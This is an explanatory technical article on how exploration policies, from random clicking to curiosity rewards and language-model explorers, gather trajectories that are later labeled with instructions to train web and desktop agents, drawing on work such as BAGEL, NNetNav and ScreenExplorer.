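# How exploration policies collect trajectories for retroactive instruction labeling in web and desktop environments

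## What does an exploration policy contribute to a labeled training example?

A web agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out written instructions by clicking, typing and scrolling in a browser. A computer-use agent does the same with a whole desktop. Developers often train these agents on demonstrations, each of which pairs an instruction with a sequence of actions that fulfills it. People can record demonstrations by hand, but the work is slow and expensive, and no team can cover every use of every website. Several research groups therefore let a program act in an interface with no particular task, then have a language model write the instruction that those actions would have fulfilled. This is called retroactive instruction labeling, or hindsight labeling. The exploration policy is the rule that picks the program's actions.

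An agent exploring an online shop without a task might open the front page, click on the kitchen department, search for "utensil organizer", set a maximum price of $25 and stop on the filtered list. A language model might then read the record of those steps and write "Find a kitchen utensil organizer for under $25." Together, the instruction and the record make a synthetic demonstration, without anyone having to think up the task. Real datasets look similar. Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected one for *NNetNav*, a method for training browser agents on their own exploration, and it contains the instruction "Find a kitchen utensil organizer within a certain budget."

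### The pipeline and its notation

*BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method of the same kind, uses τ (tau) for a trajectory and g for an instruction. A trajectory is the record of a whole episode, with observations and actions in alternation. An observation is the screenshot, HTML or accessibility tree (a text description of the elements on the screen) that the agent receives at one moment. An action is a single command, such as a click.

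An ordinary agent is an instruction-conditioned policy, π(a | h, g), which assigns a probability to each possible next action a given the episode history h and the instruction g. An exploration policy, π(a | h), conditions only on the history. In practice, it often gets a vague prompt, such as to act like a certain type of customer, but no concrete task. Running it many times produces a distribution of trajectories, p_explore(τ).

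Two more models turn those trajectories into data. The labeler reads a trajectory and writes an instruction for it, p(g | τ). The verifier takes the pair and returns s(g, τ), which is 1 if it judges that the trajectory fulfills the instruction and 0 otherwise. (Papers also call the verifier a demonstration filter, an outcome reward model or a judge.)

In the shop example, the exploration policy supplies the clicks and the resulting pages. The labeler may never see those pages. In NNetNav, a separate model call describes in a sentence or two what each action changed on the page, and the labeler works from these descriptions. If the verifier accepts the labeled trajectory, it goes into the training set, where each step becomes a separate example. The input is the instruction, the current page and the earlier actions, and the target is the next action. About 10,000 NNetNav demonstrations became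 100,000 such examples. BAGEL places the most relevant demonstrations in the agent's prompt instead of training on them.

A model that imitates a recorded trajectory also learns its detours. The agent in the shop, for example, may have opened the sale page and gone back before it found the kitchen department. For NNetNav, Murty and colleagues label the trajectory, then ask a language model which action it would take on each recorded page given the instruction. The new action replaces the old one, but the next page in the record is still the one the old action led to. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, keep the original actions but have a model mark the irrelevant ones, which training then ignores. With either method, the exploration policy still determines which pages the agent learns about, even where it no longer determines which actions the agent learns to take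 on them.

Multiplying the three components gives the relative frequency of a pair in the finished training set:

p(g, τ) ∝ p_explore(τ) × p(g | τ) × s(g, τ)

The labeler and the verifier can reweight the trajectories that exploration collects, but they cannot add new ones. If exploration never reaches the shop's returns form, p_explore(τ) is zero for every trajectory that passes through the form, and no labeler can produce a correct demonstration of returning a parcel.

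### Where the idea comes from

Hindsight labeling started in robotics as a way to deal with sparse rewards. A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, so if it is rewarded only for success and never succeeds, it has almost nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The player can still learn from the miss, because the same shot would have been good if the net had been further to the right.

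Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) needs two functions. A predicate f(s, g) returns 1 when the state s satisfies the goal g. A mapping m takes any state and returns a goal which that state satisfies, so that f(s, m(s)) = 1. When the agent pursues g but the episode ends in a state s_T that doesn't satisfy it, HER stores every step twice, once with g and once with m(s_T), and recomputes the rewards for the new goal. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the environment responds to them. The same is true on a website, where a price filter narrows the list regardless of the agent's goal.

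The gain from HER can be large. Andrychowicz and colleagues test it on a row of n bits, which the agent must turn into a target pattern by flipping one bit per step. The reward is −1 at every step until the row matches the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible patterns, so the agent will almost never reach the target by chance. A standard deep Q-network solved the problem only up to 13 bits, while the same network with HER solved it up to 50.

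The mapping m from a state to a goal is trivial with bits, since the goal is simply the state the agent reached. It is nearly as simple with a robot arm, where the goal is the object's final position. When goals are sentences, no formula turns a page of search results into "find an organizer for under $25" or checks whether the page satisfies that sentence, so researchers have to build both functions. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) trained the mapping on the agent's own successes in a small grid world, where each success pairs an instruction with a final state that satisfies it. This works only if the agent sometimes succeeds by luck, and *HIGhER* used the learned labeler only after 1,000 successes. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for these successes by using a pretrained vision-language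 model as the labeler. The web pipelines do essentially the same with a prompted language model.

*ETHER* (Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system that learns both functions together by maximizing reward can settle on a mapping that returns the same few goals for every state, or on a predicate that returns 1 for everything. Prompted models do not go through that optimization, but they could fail in a similar way. If a labeler wrote "browse the store" for every trajectory in the shop and a verifier accepted every label, the dataset would have perfect scores but teach an agent almost nothing.

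Sentences also differ from states as goals. Many states, such as a half-open menu, match nothing anyone would ask for. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) objects to applying HER directly to language for this reason, since HER treats every visited state as a possible goal. It instead relabels only where the robot has interacted with an object. A sentence can also describe the steps as well as the end state. "Sort by price, then open the second result" may be impossible to recover from the last page alone, which is one reason BAGEL's labeler reads the whole trajectory. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that follow spoken-style directions through a building. One trajectory may also fulfill several sentences. In an example from Li and colleagues,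 a household agent told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet instead put a mug in the fridge, which gets its own label. Their labeler lists every goal reached along the way, including those reached before a success.

Hindsight relabeling on the web mostly leaves out reinforcement learning. HER relabels trajectories to feed a learning algorithm that also receives true rewards from its environment. According to *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on robot control, language relabeling has served mainly to enlarge fixed datasets, and BAGEL and NNetNav fit that description. Unlike HER, they also have no original goal that the agent missed.

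### Acting first or asking first

The alternative is to write the instruction first. *Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025), a paper on mapping websites systematically, gives short algorithms for both orders. Interaction-first collection loads a website's start page N times. Each time, an agent receives general exploration instructions and produces a trajectory, which a labeler then describes. Instruction-first collection loads the start page and asks a language model, the task proposer, for a set of plausible tasks. An agent then attempts each task, and the task and trajectory enter the dataset only if a verifier accepts the attempt. The interaction-first algorithm in *Go-Browse* has no verification step, but BAGEL and NNetNav both add one.

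Exploring first gives the labeler information that a model proposing tasks in advance lacks. Such a model may propose "Delete the first post on r/callofdutyfans", which sounds like a realistic forum task but which the logged-in account may not have permission to do. NNetNav describes such instructions as plausible but not feasible, and attempting them wastes a rollout. An instruction written after exploration is based on a rollout that already exists. The proposer is also limited to what it can see. From the landing page of a code-hosting site, it could not propose finding Eric Bailey's contributions to the byteblaze project, because neither name appears there. An agent that has navigated to the contributor list can give the labeler both names.

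Proposing a task before exploring also has advantages. A language model has learned a good deal about what people want from a shop, and a proposer uses that knowledge immediately, whereas Gandhi and Neubig note that an explorer without a task may spend many steps without finding anything of interest. Since its episodes are independent, it may also keep returning to the same easily found pages. Some NNetNav instructions seem aimless. One asks the agent to switch a forum profile to German and to the time zone of Accra, "and then view the search results for 'r/art'", which is feasible but hard to imagine anyone requesting.

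### How far "feasible by definition" holds

Murty and colleagues call a retroactive instruction "feasible by definition" in the NNetNav paper. The trajectory was feasible, at least on that day and from that starting state, because the agent carried it out. But the label is a language model's guess at what the actions accomplished, and it can be wrong. If the labeler in the shop example writes "Find the cheapest utensil organizer", the demonstration is false even if the task is easy, because the agent never sorted by price. If it writes "Buy a utensil organizer", the label describes a purchase that did not happen. The phrase "within a certain budget" gives no amount, so it is hard to say what would count as failing the task.

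The verifier should catch such cases, but it is another prompted model. In NNetNav, it is prompted to give a score from 1 to 5, and it may give a 4 if there are minor errors or the task is more than 70% complete. NNetNav also uses the same language model as explorer, labeler and verifier, so a misreading of the page in one role may well recur in another. *ANCHOR* (2026) gives some idea of the error rate for a similar verifier in a pipeline for graphical interfaces. Human annotators, blind to the verifier's verdicts, judged 100 trajectories against their summarized instructions and agreed with the verifier on 87 (95% confidence interval 79.0% to 92.2%).

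Cideron and colleagues found that their grid-world agent tolerated wrong labels surprisingly well. Each instruction named four attributes of an object, and they corrupted each attribute with probability one half, which left about one instruction in sixteen fully correct. The agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect labels. But it also received true rewards for its original instructions, which could help correct for wrong labels, and an agent that only imitates labeled trajectories lacks those rewards. The BAGEL results are more worrying. An automatic filter had already screened the demonstrations, but when Murty and colleagues removed by hand the remaining ones that did not achieve their instructions, performance on ten simulated web tasks rose by a further 7 percentage points.

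### Measuring the contribution

Researchers usually compare exploration policies by training the same agent on each policy's data and testing it on a benchmark that has its own tasks. Five benchmarks appear repeatedly in these comparisons.

- MiniWoB++ is a collection of small synthetic web pages, with tasks that range from clicking a button to booking a flight. A script generates variations of each instruction, and the page computes the reward itself.
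- WebArena consists of 812 tasks on five self-hosted websites: a shop, the shop's administration panel, a Reddit-like forum, a GitLab code host and a map. Each task has its own automatic check. Humans complete 78% of them.
- WebVoyager uses live websites such as Amazon and BBC News, and a vision-language model judges success from screenshots. Live sites change, and for NNetNav Murty and colleagues had to leave out the tasks on Google Flights and Booking because they were no longer feasible.
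- AndroidWorld tests agents in the apps of an emulated Android phone. As *HATS* (2026) describes the protocol, the final state must match the target state exactly, within a step limit set for each task.
- OSWorld covers desktop software. For office tasks, *AJ-Bench* (2026) explains, scripts compare the agent's output with reference files. The scripts can be too strict: *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a manual audit of their verdicts turned up no false successes but several false failures, among them an agent that saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg" when the script expected "Huashan Mountain.jpg" or one of two other names.

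One experiment on MiniWoB++ and WebArena comes close to isolating what exploration contributes. For NNetNav, Murty and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on equal numbers of instruction-first and interaction-first demonstrations, which had passed the same verifier. They also built a hybrid: keep the instructions that exploration had led to, throw away the trajectories, and have the data-collecting model produce new ones with the instruction in hand. On WebArena the untrained model completed 1.0% of tasks. Instruction-first data brought it to 4.2%, the hybrid to 6.0% and the full interaction-first data to 7.2%. On eight MiniWoB++ tasks the mean rewards were 0.28 without training, 0.28 again with instruction-first data, 0.36 with the hybrid and 0.48 with interaction-first data. (The paper's running text gives the advantage over instruction-first data as 12 points and 1.2 points.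 Those figures match the gap to the hybrid; the table puts the advantage at 20 and 3.0.)

If the hybrid is a fair comparison, exploration contributes through both the instructions and the trajectories. The better instructions it leads to add 1.8 points on WebArena, and pairing them with its trajectories adds another 1.2. I would not rely on the exact split, since 1.2 points is only about ten of 812 tasks, and the interaction-first data also benefited from NNetNav's abandoning of unpromising episodes. Acting first is also not always better. BAGEL did better with it on MiniWoB++, but Murty and colleagues used the instruction-first variant for their main results on ToolQA, a set of questions that an agent answers by calling databases and calculators.

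## How much of an interface do random and curiosity-driven clicking reach?

The simplest exploration policy clicks at random. If a page has n clickable elements, a uniform random policy gives each of them the same probability:

π(a | h) = 1/n

The choice of action does not depend on the history h. The program is as likely to click "Terms and conditions" as "Add to cart", and as likely to go back as to go on. Such a policy needs no model, and given unlimited time it would reach almost any page that clicks alone can reach, but the time needed grows exponentially with the number of clicks between the start and the page.

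### The cost of depth

Suppose the returns form in the online shop is three clicks from the front page: "Account", "Orders", "Return an item". The 720,000 screenshots that Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected for *Explorer*, a pipeline that refines a task while a language model is browsing, show 46.3 elements on average. We can use that average as a realistic number of things to click on each page.

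If one click in 46.3 is right at each step, a three-click episode reaches the form with probability p = (1/46.3)³, or about one in 99,000. The probability that N independent episodes all miss it is (1 − p)^N. For a 95% chance of at least one success, that has to fall to 0.05:

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 297,000

At one second per click, this is about ten days of clicking for a single visit to the form.

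| Clicks needed | Chance per episode | Episodes for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 46 | about 140 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,100 | about 6,400 |
| 3 | 1 in 99,000 | about 297,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 4.6 million | about 13.8 million |

The calculation assumes that every element is clickable, that every page has the average number of elements, and that only one path leads to the form. Real sites are usually easier to get through at random. The program can leave out elements that do nothing when clicked, and a shop may also link to its returns form from the footer. Variation in page size also improves the odds. Three pages with 10, 40 and 89 elements have the same average, but the chance of clicking correctly through all of them is one in 35,600. Typing lowers the odds, since the form may ask for an order number and a random string won't be one. The average also comes only from successful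 trajectories, so it may not fit the pages a random program would reach.

A program that picks pixels instead of elements does worse because a 100 × 30 pixel button covers about 1/690 of a 1920 × 1080 screen, and large banners get most of the clicks.

A program that never repeated a three-click sequence would still need about 94,000 episodes for the same 95% chance, roughly a third as many as a program without memory. *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding et al., 2026), a method for collecting desktop trajectories, describes the same growth for a tree of interface states. With N branches at each state and a depth of D, naive expansion takes space of order N^D. Trying each control once on each distinct page takes far fewer clicks than trying each sequence, but the program must recognize pages it has already seen.

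Retroactive labeling does not depend on reaching the returns form, since the labeler can describe wherever the episode ended. But random clicking often fails to open new and useful pages, because websites repeat their menus everywhere and many clicks lead back to the same few pages. If half of the elements on each page are header and footer links to top-level pages, a run of five random clicks has only a 1 in 32 chance of avoiding them all. The random policy then produces many trajectories, but most stay near the start page.

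### What early web agents ran into

Researchers met this problem before language models could browse. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built reproducible offline copies of websites and trained agents on them with behavioral cloning (imitating recorded human actions) and reinforcement learning. The agents completed a range of tasks, but random trial and error seems to have contributed little to the harder ones, judging by Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. Even with about 200 demonstrations per task on average, sparse rewards kept the World of Bits system from learning many tasks well. On a flight-booking form, it had around 80 demonstrations and earned an average reward of 0.57 out of 1.

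Liu and colleagues copied their version of the flight form from the mobile site of Alaska Airlines. It has over 200 elements and takes at least 11 actions. They state that a random agent has a chance of less than 10⁻²⁰ of earning any positive reward. This is a bound, since nobody could run enough episodes to measure the chance, but it is consistent with a simple calculation. The probability of choosing the one right element out of 200 eleven times in a row is about 5 × 10⁻²⁶. The looser bound leaves some room for partial credit, which the agent earns by filling in all the required fields and getting some of them right.

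Their remedy was to keep the randomness but shrink the set of choices. From each human demonstration, their program derives workflows, which are sequences of loose constraints such as "click an email title, click a 'Forward' button, type into a textbox, click 'Send'". At each step, the exploration policy chooses a constraint z and then picks uniformly among the actions that satisfy it on the current page s:

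p(a | z, s) = 1/|z(s)|

The policy still clicks at random, but the constraints leave it fewer candidates at each step. If they left two at each of the flight form's 11 steps, a random sequence would be right once in 2,048 tries. The policy gradually learns which constraints lead to rewards, and a neural network learns from the policy's successful episodes and from its own attempts.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on tasks that became part of MiniWoB++, using 10 demonstrations each. On an email task, the workflow policy alone completed 3% of test episodes, while the network reached 99%. The same network reached 43% when trained with behavioral cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. An exploration policy can fail almost every time and still be useful if something recognizes its rare successes. On a 12-step task that required acting on every matching tweet, the workflow policy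 and the network both scored 0%, presumably because exploration had found too little to learn from. On the flight form, with the same two airports and two dates as in World of Bits, the method reached an average reward of 0.97 with just one demonstration.

Another response was to make the tasks easier. When there are no demonstrations, *Learning to Navigate the Web* generates new, smaller instructions and trains the agent on those. Its agent handled forms with up to 100 elements and reached 100% success in several difficult environments.

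In World of Bits and workflow-guided exploration, agents have an instruction from the start and a program checks the outcome, so neither supplies trajectories to a retroactive labeler. Liu and colleagues store only the episodes with full reward for replay, though a labeler might have been able to use some of the others.

### Paying a program for surprises

Curiosity rewards replace the missing task reward with one the program can compute itself. Reinforcement learning then makes the actions that earned this reward more likely, so the policy no longer chooses actions uniformly at random. The rewards come in two main kinds.

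A visit-count bonus favors whatever the program has tried least. *HATS*, a pipeline that explores phone apps and websites by tree search, has a bonus of this sort. At a page v where it has tried every action at least once, *HATS* picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(v, a) + C √( ln(N(v) + 1) / (N(v, a) + 1) )

Here Q(v, a) is the average reward that followed the action, N(v) is the number of visits to the page, N(v, a) is the number of times the program took the action there, and C sets the weight of the bonus. With C = 1 and 100 visits to a page, a link the program has clicked once gets a bonus of 1.52, and a link it has clicked 24 times gets 0.43. The second link therefore needs a much higher average reward to be chosen over the first.

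The other kind of reward uses prediction error. A model, usually called a world model, learns to predict the next screen from the current screen and the action. The program gets a larger reward when the prediction is worse, on the theory that bad predictions mean unfamiliar screens. As the model trains on the pages it has seen, they become predictable and stop producing a reward. In a variant called random network distillation, one network learns to reproduce the output of another network with fixed random weights, instead of predicting transitions. Its error tends to be large on states unlike those it trained on.

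Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenExplorer*, used prediction error to train an exploring agent on a Linux desktop. The agent, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL-3B), sees a screenshot and a standing instruction to explore as much as it can, then outputs an intention and an action. The curiosity reward for a step is

r_world = 1 − sim(s′, ŝ)

where s′ is the screen that appeared, ŝ is the world model's prediction, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Niu and colleagues compute it once for the image and once for the text on the screen. They add rewards for changing the screen, for making the rest of the episode look different from what came before, and for stating an intention that fits the visible text. An action in the wrong format earns nothing.

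Before training, the model clicked at near-random coordinates, and in one case it double-clicked at (123, 456), which it had copied from an example in its prompt. By training episode 50 it could open desktop applications, by episode 80 it went from the Firefox start page to a particular website, and by episode 100 it was opening news articles and navigating LibreOffice. About 200 training steps took 26 hours on one GPU.

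Niu and colleagues ran each model for 20 episodes of 10 steps and measured how much the resulting screens differed from each other. Training raised the average diversity score from 0.21 to 0.51. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model from the same family, scored 0.43 without this training, and the best of the other GUI models scored 0.45. Without the world-model reward, training stalled early, and the agent struggled even to format its output correctly. An agent trained with only the world-model reward got past that stage but explored less well than one trained with all the rewards.

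These scores are hard to translate into interface coverage. Training rewards the agent for producing dissimilar screens, which the evaluation also measures, so some improvement was expected. Opening twenty news articles produces screens with very different text and pictures but uses only one function of one website. Nobody counted how many applications, menus or settings the agent reached. ScreenExplorer's lead also narrows when diversity is measured across episodes, which matters more for a dataset than variety within one episode. A rival model had the highest visual diversity across episodes, at 0.76 against 0.72 for the best ScreenExplorer result.

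Niu and colleagues attribute the world model's benefit to greater variation in the rewards. The learning algorithm compares each action's reward with the average of its group, so it learns little when all rewards are nearly equal. In their account, the curiosity term widened the differences between rewards and gave the algorithm a clearer direction at the start. Another reward with enough variation might also have helped, so novelty itself may matter less.

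In a later stage of ScreenExplorer, a language model filters individual steps and rewrites the agent's stated intentions as task objectives. This is not hindsight labeling, because the agent wrote those intentions before it acted and the automatic filter does not check whether the action achieved them.

### Screens that change by themselves

Curiosity has a weakness that reinforcement learning researchers call the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for surprise will stay in front of a television showing random static, because it can never predict the next frame. Websites have many similar sources of unpredictable content, such as advertisements that change on each reload and feeds that get new posts every minute.

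For squared error, the difficulty is easy to write down. Given the current screen and action, the expected error of a prediction ŝ is

E‖s′ − ŝ‖² = ‖E[s′] − ŝ‖² + Var(s′)

Training reduces the first term, which measures what the model has yet to learn, but not the second, which measures how much the screen varies on its own. Suppose the shop's front page shows one of ten advertisements at random. Even a perfect world model can only predict a mixture of the ten, so the program keeps earning reward for reloading the page. The returns form looks the same every time, so after enough visits the program earns almost no reward for opening it and has a lasting incentive to reload the advertisements instead.

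Niu and colleagues saw similar behavior in their agents, some of which got stuck clicking the first news item or opening video sites. The world model's error dipped slightly early in training and then fluctuated at a high level. Niu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of lasting curiosity, but the error would follow the same curve if an agent kept opening unpredictable news. To address the repetition, they retrained the original model on selected steps from the earlier run, which raised the average diversity score slightly, to between 0.53 and 0.55. When the selection is automatic, however, it keeps only steps with above-average rewards, so it could also preserve the tendency to click on news.

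A reward based on visit counts doesn't require prediction, but it needs a rule for deciding when two screens are the same page. If any difference in text makes a screen new, each refresh of a feed counts as a new page and the bonus never shrinks. If the rule ignores text, the program may treat "Order confirmed" and "Payment failed" as one page because they share a layout. The right rule depends on which changes matter to a user, and neither kind of curiosity reward includes that information.

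### Labeling a walk without a purpose

A correct description of a random trajectory is not always a useful task. Under the same assumptions as before, about 2,160 of 100,000 random episodes in the shop will start by going to a particular one-click destination. About 47 will start with a particular two-click path, and one will start with the three-click path to the returns form. If the labeler names every destination correctly, the dataset will be full of instructions such as "Open the kitchen department". A verifier will accept these, and the agent will train on thousands of examples of opening a department and one of reaching the returns form.

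Longer trajectories give the labeler more material, but often no purpose connects the steps. *HATS* describes unguided exploration sequences as typically noisy and repetitive. In one example, the program moves between calendar pages so much that nobody could tell which date it was looking for. This description comes from a paper that proposes an alternative, and the paper doesn't count how many random trajectories are unusable. Its method selects a coherent part of the episode before labeling it, then runs the instruction from the state where that part began and keeps the pair only if the new actions match the old ones well enough. Finding the right part takes judgment, because a ten-step episode contains 45 continuous stretches of two or more steps.

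Some purposeless steps remain in the final instructions. One instruction from *HATS* is to rename an audio recording, but only after copying the old name and pasting it over itself. Two rounds of refinement added the app's package name and a final click on "Save" but kept the copying and pasting. Another instruction, about reading Google's privacy pages, ends with tapping a logo "to refresh or reload the page". Both describe how to reproduce the recorded clicks, but hardly anyone would give an agent such instructions.

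*GUI-ReWalk* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which some later papers cite as UI-ReWalk, starts with a random walk but then pursues inferred goals before retroactive labeling. On a phone or desktop, the program picks an action type uniformly at random, such as a click or a scroll, and then a random element. If the action is typing, a language model supplies the text. After some steps, a language model infers from where the walk ended a goal that takes no more than three further actions. The program pursues that goal, and after another, shorter random walk it may move on to a related task in another application. At the end of each phase, a language model writes an instruction for every step and one for the whole sequence.

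The random walk therefore provides a starting point, and the language model determines most of the task's purpose. In one episode, the program wandered through the phone's settings to its emergency information, entered "Penicillin Allergy" and saved it. A model proposing tasks from the home screen would probably not have proposed this. The labeler is also prompted to omit accidental clicks and other steps that do not serve the goal, so parts of the walk may never appear in the final instruction.

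The dataset has more than 50,000 tasks with an average of 22.5 steps, but few of those steps look random. Scrolls make up 1.03% of the desktop actions and clicks 78%. If scrolling was always one of five equally likely action types, as the description of the random phase suggests, random steps make up at most about 5% of the desktop data. Choosing the action type first also lowers the chance of clicking any particular element. With five types and 46.3 elements, that chance is one in 232, compared with one in 46 for a program that only clicks.

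Some random walks switched on airplane mode or cut off an app's network access, which ruined the steps that followed. Others reached login pages. Lin and colleagues removed those trajectories for privacy, so the data lacks tasks that require being logged in.

Training on the data improved a 7-billion-parameter model on several tests that compare predicted actions with recorded ones. On AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, its step success rate rose from 85.0% to 96.3% when each step came with its own instruction, but fell from 69.8% to 66.2% when the model got only the overall goal. Lin and colleagues did not train a model on data collected without the random walk, so their results don't show whether the random steps helped.

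## What changes when a language model chooses the clicks?

A language model can read the text on links and buttons, so it can favor the ones that look useful. It can also type an email address into an email field. *BAGEL* uses a language model both to explore and to clean up the trajectories it collects. The explorer is PaLM-2, a Google language model, which gets no task and samples each action from its own probabilities. In the abstract, Murty and colleagues call these initial trajectories "randomly explored", but the model does not choose uniformly among actions.

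### Sampling from a model

At each step, the explorer's prompt contains the page's HTML, the kinds of action available (click, hover, type, clear) and a short account of the episode so far. The objective given in the prompt is to discover "diverse and interesting tasks" that a human might give an agent. The model writes a thought and then an action in plain English, such as "Click on the datepicker", or "Finish" to end the episode. A second prompted model finds the matching element and issues the browser command. If the command fails, the explorer receives the error message and tries something else. The episode ends if five attempts produce no valid action.

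The randomness comes from how the model picks its words. It computes a score z_i for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and sampling at temperature T picks token i with probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Murty's doctoral thesis, *Building the Learning-from-Interaction Pipeline for Large Language Models* (2025), gives the temperature as 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature flattens them, but no temperature makes the model click uniformly at random. At the extreme, it would choose uniformly among tokens, and most random strings of tokens don't name a button.

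A language model reaches the pages it favors much sooner than a uniform clicker does, but it may take much longer to reach the others. A uniform clicker had about one chance in 99,000 of reaching the shop's returns form in three clicks. If the model gives the right link a probability of 10% on each of the three pages, the chance is one in 1,000, and about 3,000 episodes are enough for a 95% chance of at least one visit. If the model rates returning a parcel as uninteresting and gives the right link only 0.5% on each page, the chance falls to one in eight million.

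*BAGEL* was tested partly on MiniWoB++, where pages are small and depth matters less. Doing things in a sensible order and typing suitable text probably matter more there. One of its demonstrations opens an email from Darcy, clicks "forward", types "Dionis" into the address field and sends it. A uniform random clicker might press the same buttons, but it would have nothing to type. Murty and colleagues did not run *BAGEL* with a uniform random explorer, so nobody knows how much of its performance comes from letting a model choose the clicks.

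### From wandering to a date

The explorer's trajectories can still be aimless, so *BAGEL* does not simply label them and stop. It alternates between two steps, where t counts the rounds:

g^t ~ p_label(g | τ^t)

τ^(t+1) ~ p_agent(τ | g^t)

The labeler first writes an instruction for the trajectory. The verifier, or filter, then scores the instruction and trajectory as a pair from 1 to 5. If the score is high enough, the pair becomes a demonstration. If not, an agent starts again from the initial page and tries to carry out the instruction, which produces a new trajectory for the labeler. The loop ends after five rounds even if no pair has scored high enough. The same PaLM-2 model is used for every role, with different prompts.

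Murty illustrates this with a run on choose-date, a MiniWoB++ page with a date field, a pop-up calendar and a submit button. The explorer opened the calendar, clicked "Next", "Prev", "Next", "Prev" and "Prev" again, and finished. The labeler wrote "Change month from December to October". These clicks lead from December to October only if the first "Next" did nothing, presumably because the calendar ends in December. The label therefore seems correct, but the filter rejected the pair, and Murty does not explain why.

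The agent then received that label as its instruction. It opened the calendar, clicked "Next" once and "Prev" twice, picked the 7th and stopped. The labeler described this as "Change month to October 7th and submit", which was wrong because the agent had not submitted, and the filter rejected it too. With this label as its new instruction, the agent opened the calendar, clicked "Prev" twice, picked the 7th and clicked "Submit". The labeler wrote the same description, which was now correct, and the filter accepted it.

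The final task resulted in large part from two mistakes. The agent picked a day that its instruction did not mention, and the labeler reported a submission that had not happened. Both mistakes brought the task closer to what people do with a date form. Farama Foundation's documentation for *choose-date-medium*, a variant of the same page, gives "Select 11/03/2016 as the date and hit submit" as an example instruction. *BAGEL*'s sentence is clumsier but describes the same sort of task.

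The labeler's prompt encourages this kind of mistake. It contains the premise that a human gave the agent a precise instruction, and the model has to guess that instruction so that every action contributes to the goal. The premise is false for the first trajectory, since there was no instruction and several clicks contributed nothing. There is an instruction to guess from the second trajectory on.

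Re-execution can also add actions that exploration missed, which labeling and filtering alone cannot do. The explorer in this run never picked a day or clicked "Submit", but the finished demonstration includes both actions.

### Where the rounds move the data

Murty and colleagues describe the effect of the loop with an equation for the distribution of trajectories after k rounds:

p_k(τ) = Σ_{τ′, g′} p_{k−1}(τ′) × p_label(g′ | τ′) × p_agent(τ | g′)

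Here τ′ is a trajectory from the previous round and g′ is an instruction that the labeler might write for it. The sum covers every route from an old trajectory through an instruction to the new one. (The paper derives this from two simpler equations. The second of them, which the thesis repeats, has p_label(τ′ | g′), the probability of a trajectory given an instruction. The labeler works in the other direction, so the arguments appear to be reversed. The combined equation has them in the right order.)

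A trajectory becomes more common if the labeler often writes instructions that lead the agent to produce it. If no instruction does, it disappears after one round, however often the explorer produced it. Clicking back and forth through a calendar is likely to disappear because the labeler is unlikely to write "go forward a month, then back, then forward again". A visit to the returns form can disappear even if the labeler describes it well, because the agent may fail to find the form again.

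A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20% of the explorer's trajectories in the shop have a clear purpose. In each round, a purposeful trajectory leads to another purposeful one 90% of the time, and an aimless one leads to a purposeful one 60% of the time. The purposeful share rises from 20% to 66%, then to 80% and 84%, and would eventually settle at 86%. A better explorer that starts at 60% would reach 78%, 83% and 85%. The gap between the two explorers shrinks from 40 points to about one after three rounds. With each round, the data depends less on how it was first collected, which helps when exploration is poor but also erases what a good explorer found.

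The filter, which the equation leaves out, slows this down. A trajectory whose first label passes becomes a demonstration without re-execution. Rejected pairs go through re-execution, at most five times.

### What the rounds were worth

For each test instruction, a retriever found the three demonstrations with the most similar instructions and put them in the agent's prompt. For MiniWoB++, Murty and colleagues began with 60 explored trajectories, apparently for each interface, and capped every episode at 15 steps. They kept the ten hardest of 55 tasks used in earlier work. PaLM-2 scored below 0.95 on each of these ten without demonstrations. Each score is an average over 50 variations of a task.

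They also ran an instruction-first version, which starts with 60 instructions proposed from the initial page and then follows the same loop. For ToolQA, both versions started with 200 trajectories or instructions. The table gives the mean reward on MiniWoB++ (out of 100) and the F1 score on ToolQA, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | MiniWoB++ | ToolQA |
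|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 40.9 |
| Instruction-first, no re-execution of labels | 52.0 | 38.8 |
| Instruction-first, full loop | 56.0 | 43.3 |
| Trajectory-first, no re-execution of labels | 53.0 | 40.9 |
| Trajectory-first, full loop | 61.0 | 42.2 |

On MiniWoB++, labeling the explored trajectories once and filtering them raised the success rate by 6.2 points, and the repeated rounds added another 8. Choose-date, tic-tac-toe and a page with an autocomplete field each improved by about 20 points. Without the repeated rounds, whether collection began with a trajectory or an instruction made a difference of only one point (five successful episodes out of 500), compared with five points when the rounds were included.

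The equation suggests the opposite, since repeated rounds should make the starting point matter less. Five rounds may be too few for that, and the filter preserves whatever it accepts early. Trajectory-first collection may also give the loop better data. Murty and colleagues suggest that PaLM-2's prior over instructions for these pages doesn't match the benchmark's instructions, and a proposer relies on that prior from the start.

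The comparison has a weakness, however. Every variant started with the same number of trajectories or instructions, but the full loop gave each one several chances to pass the filter. The full loop therefore probably produced more demonstrations as well as better ones, so the retriever had more to choose from. A fairer test would have let the single-pass version keep exploring until it had as many accepted demonstrations as the full loop.

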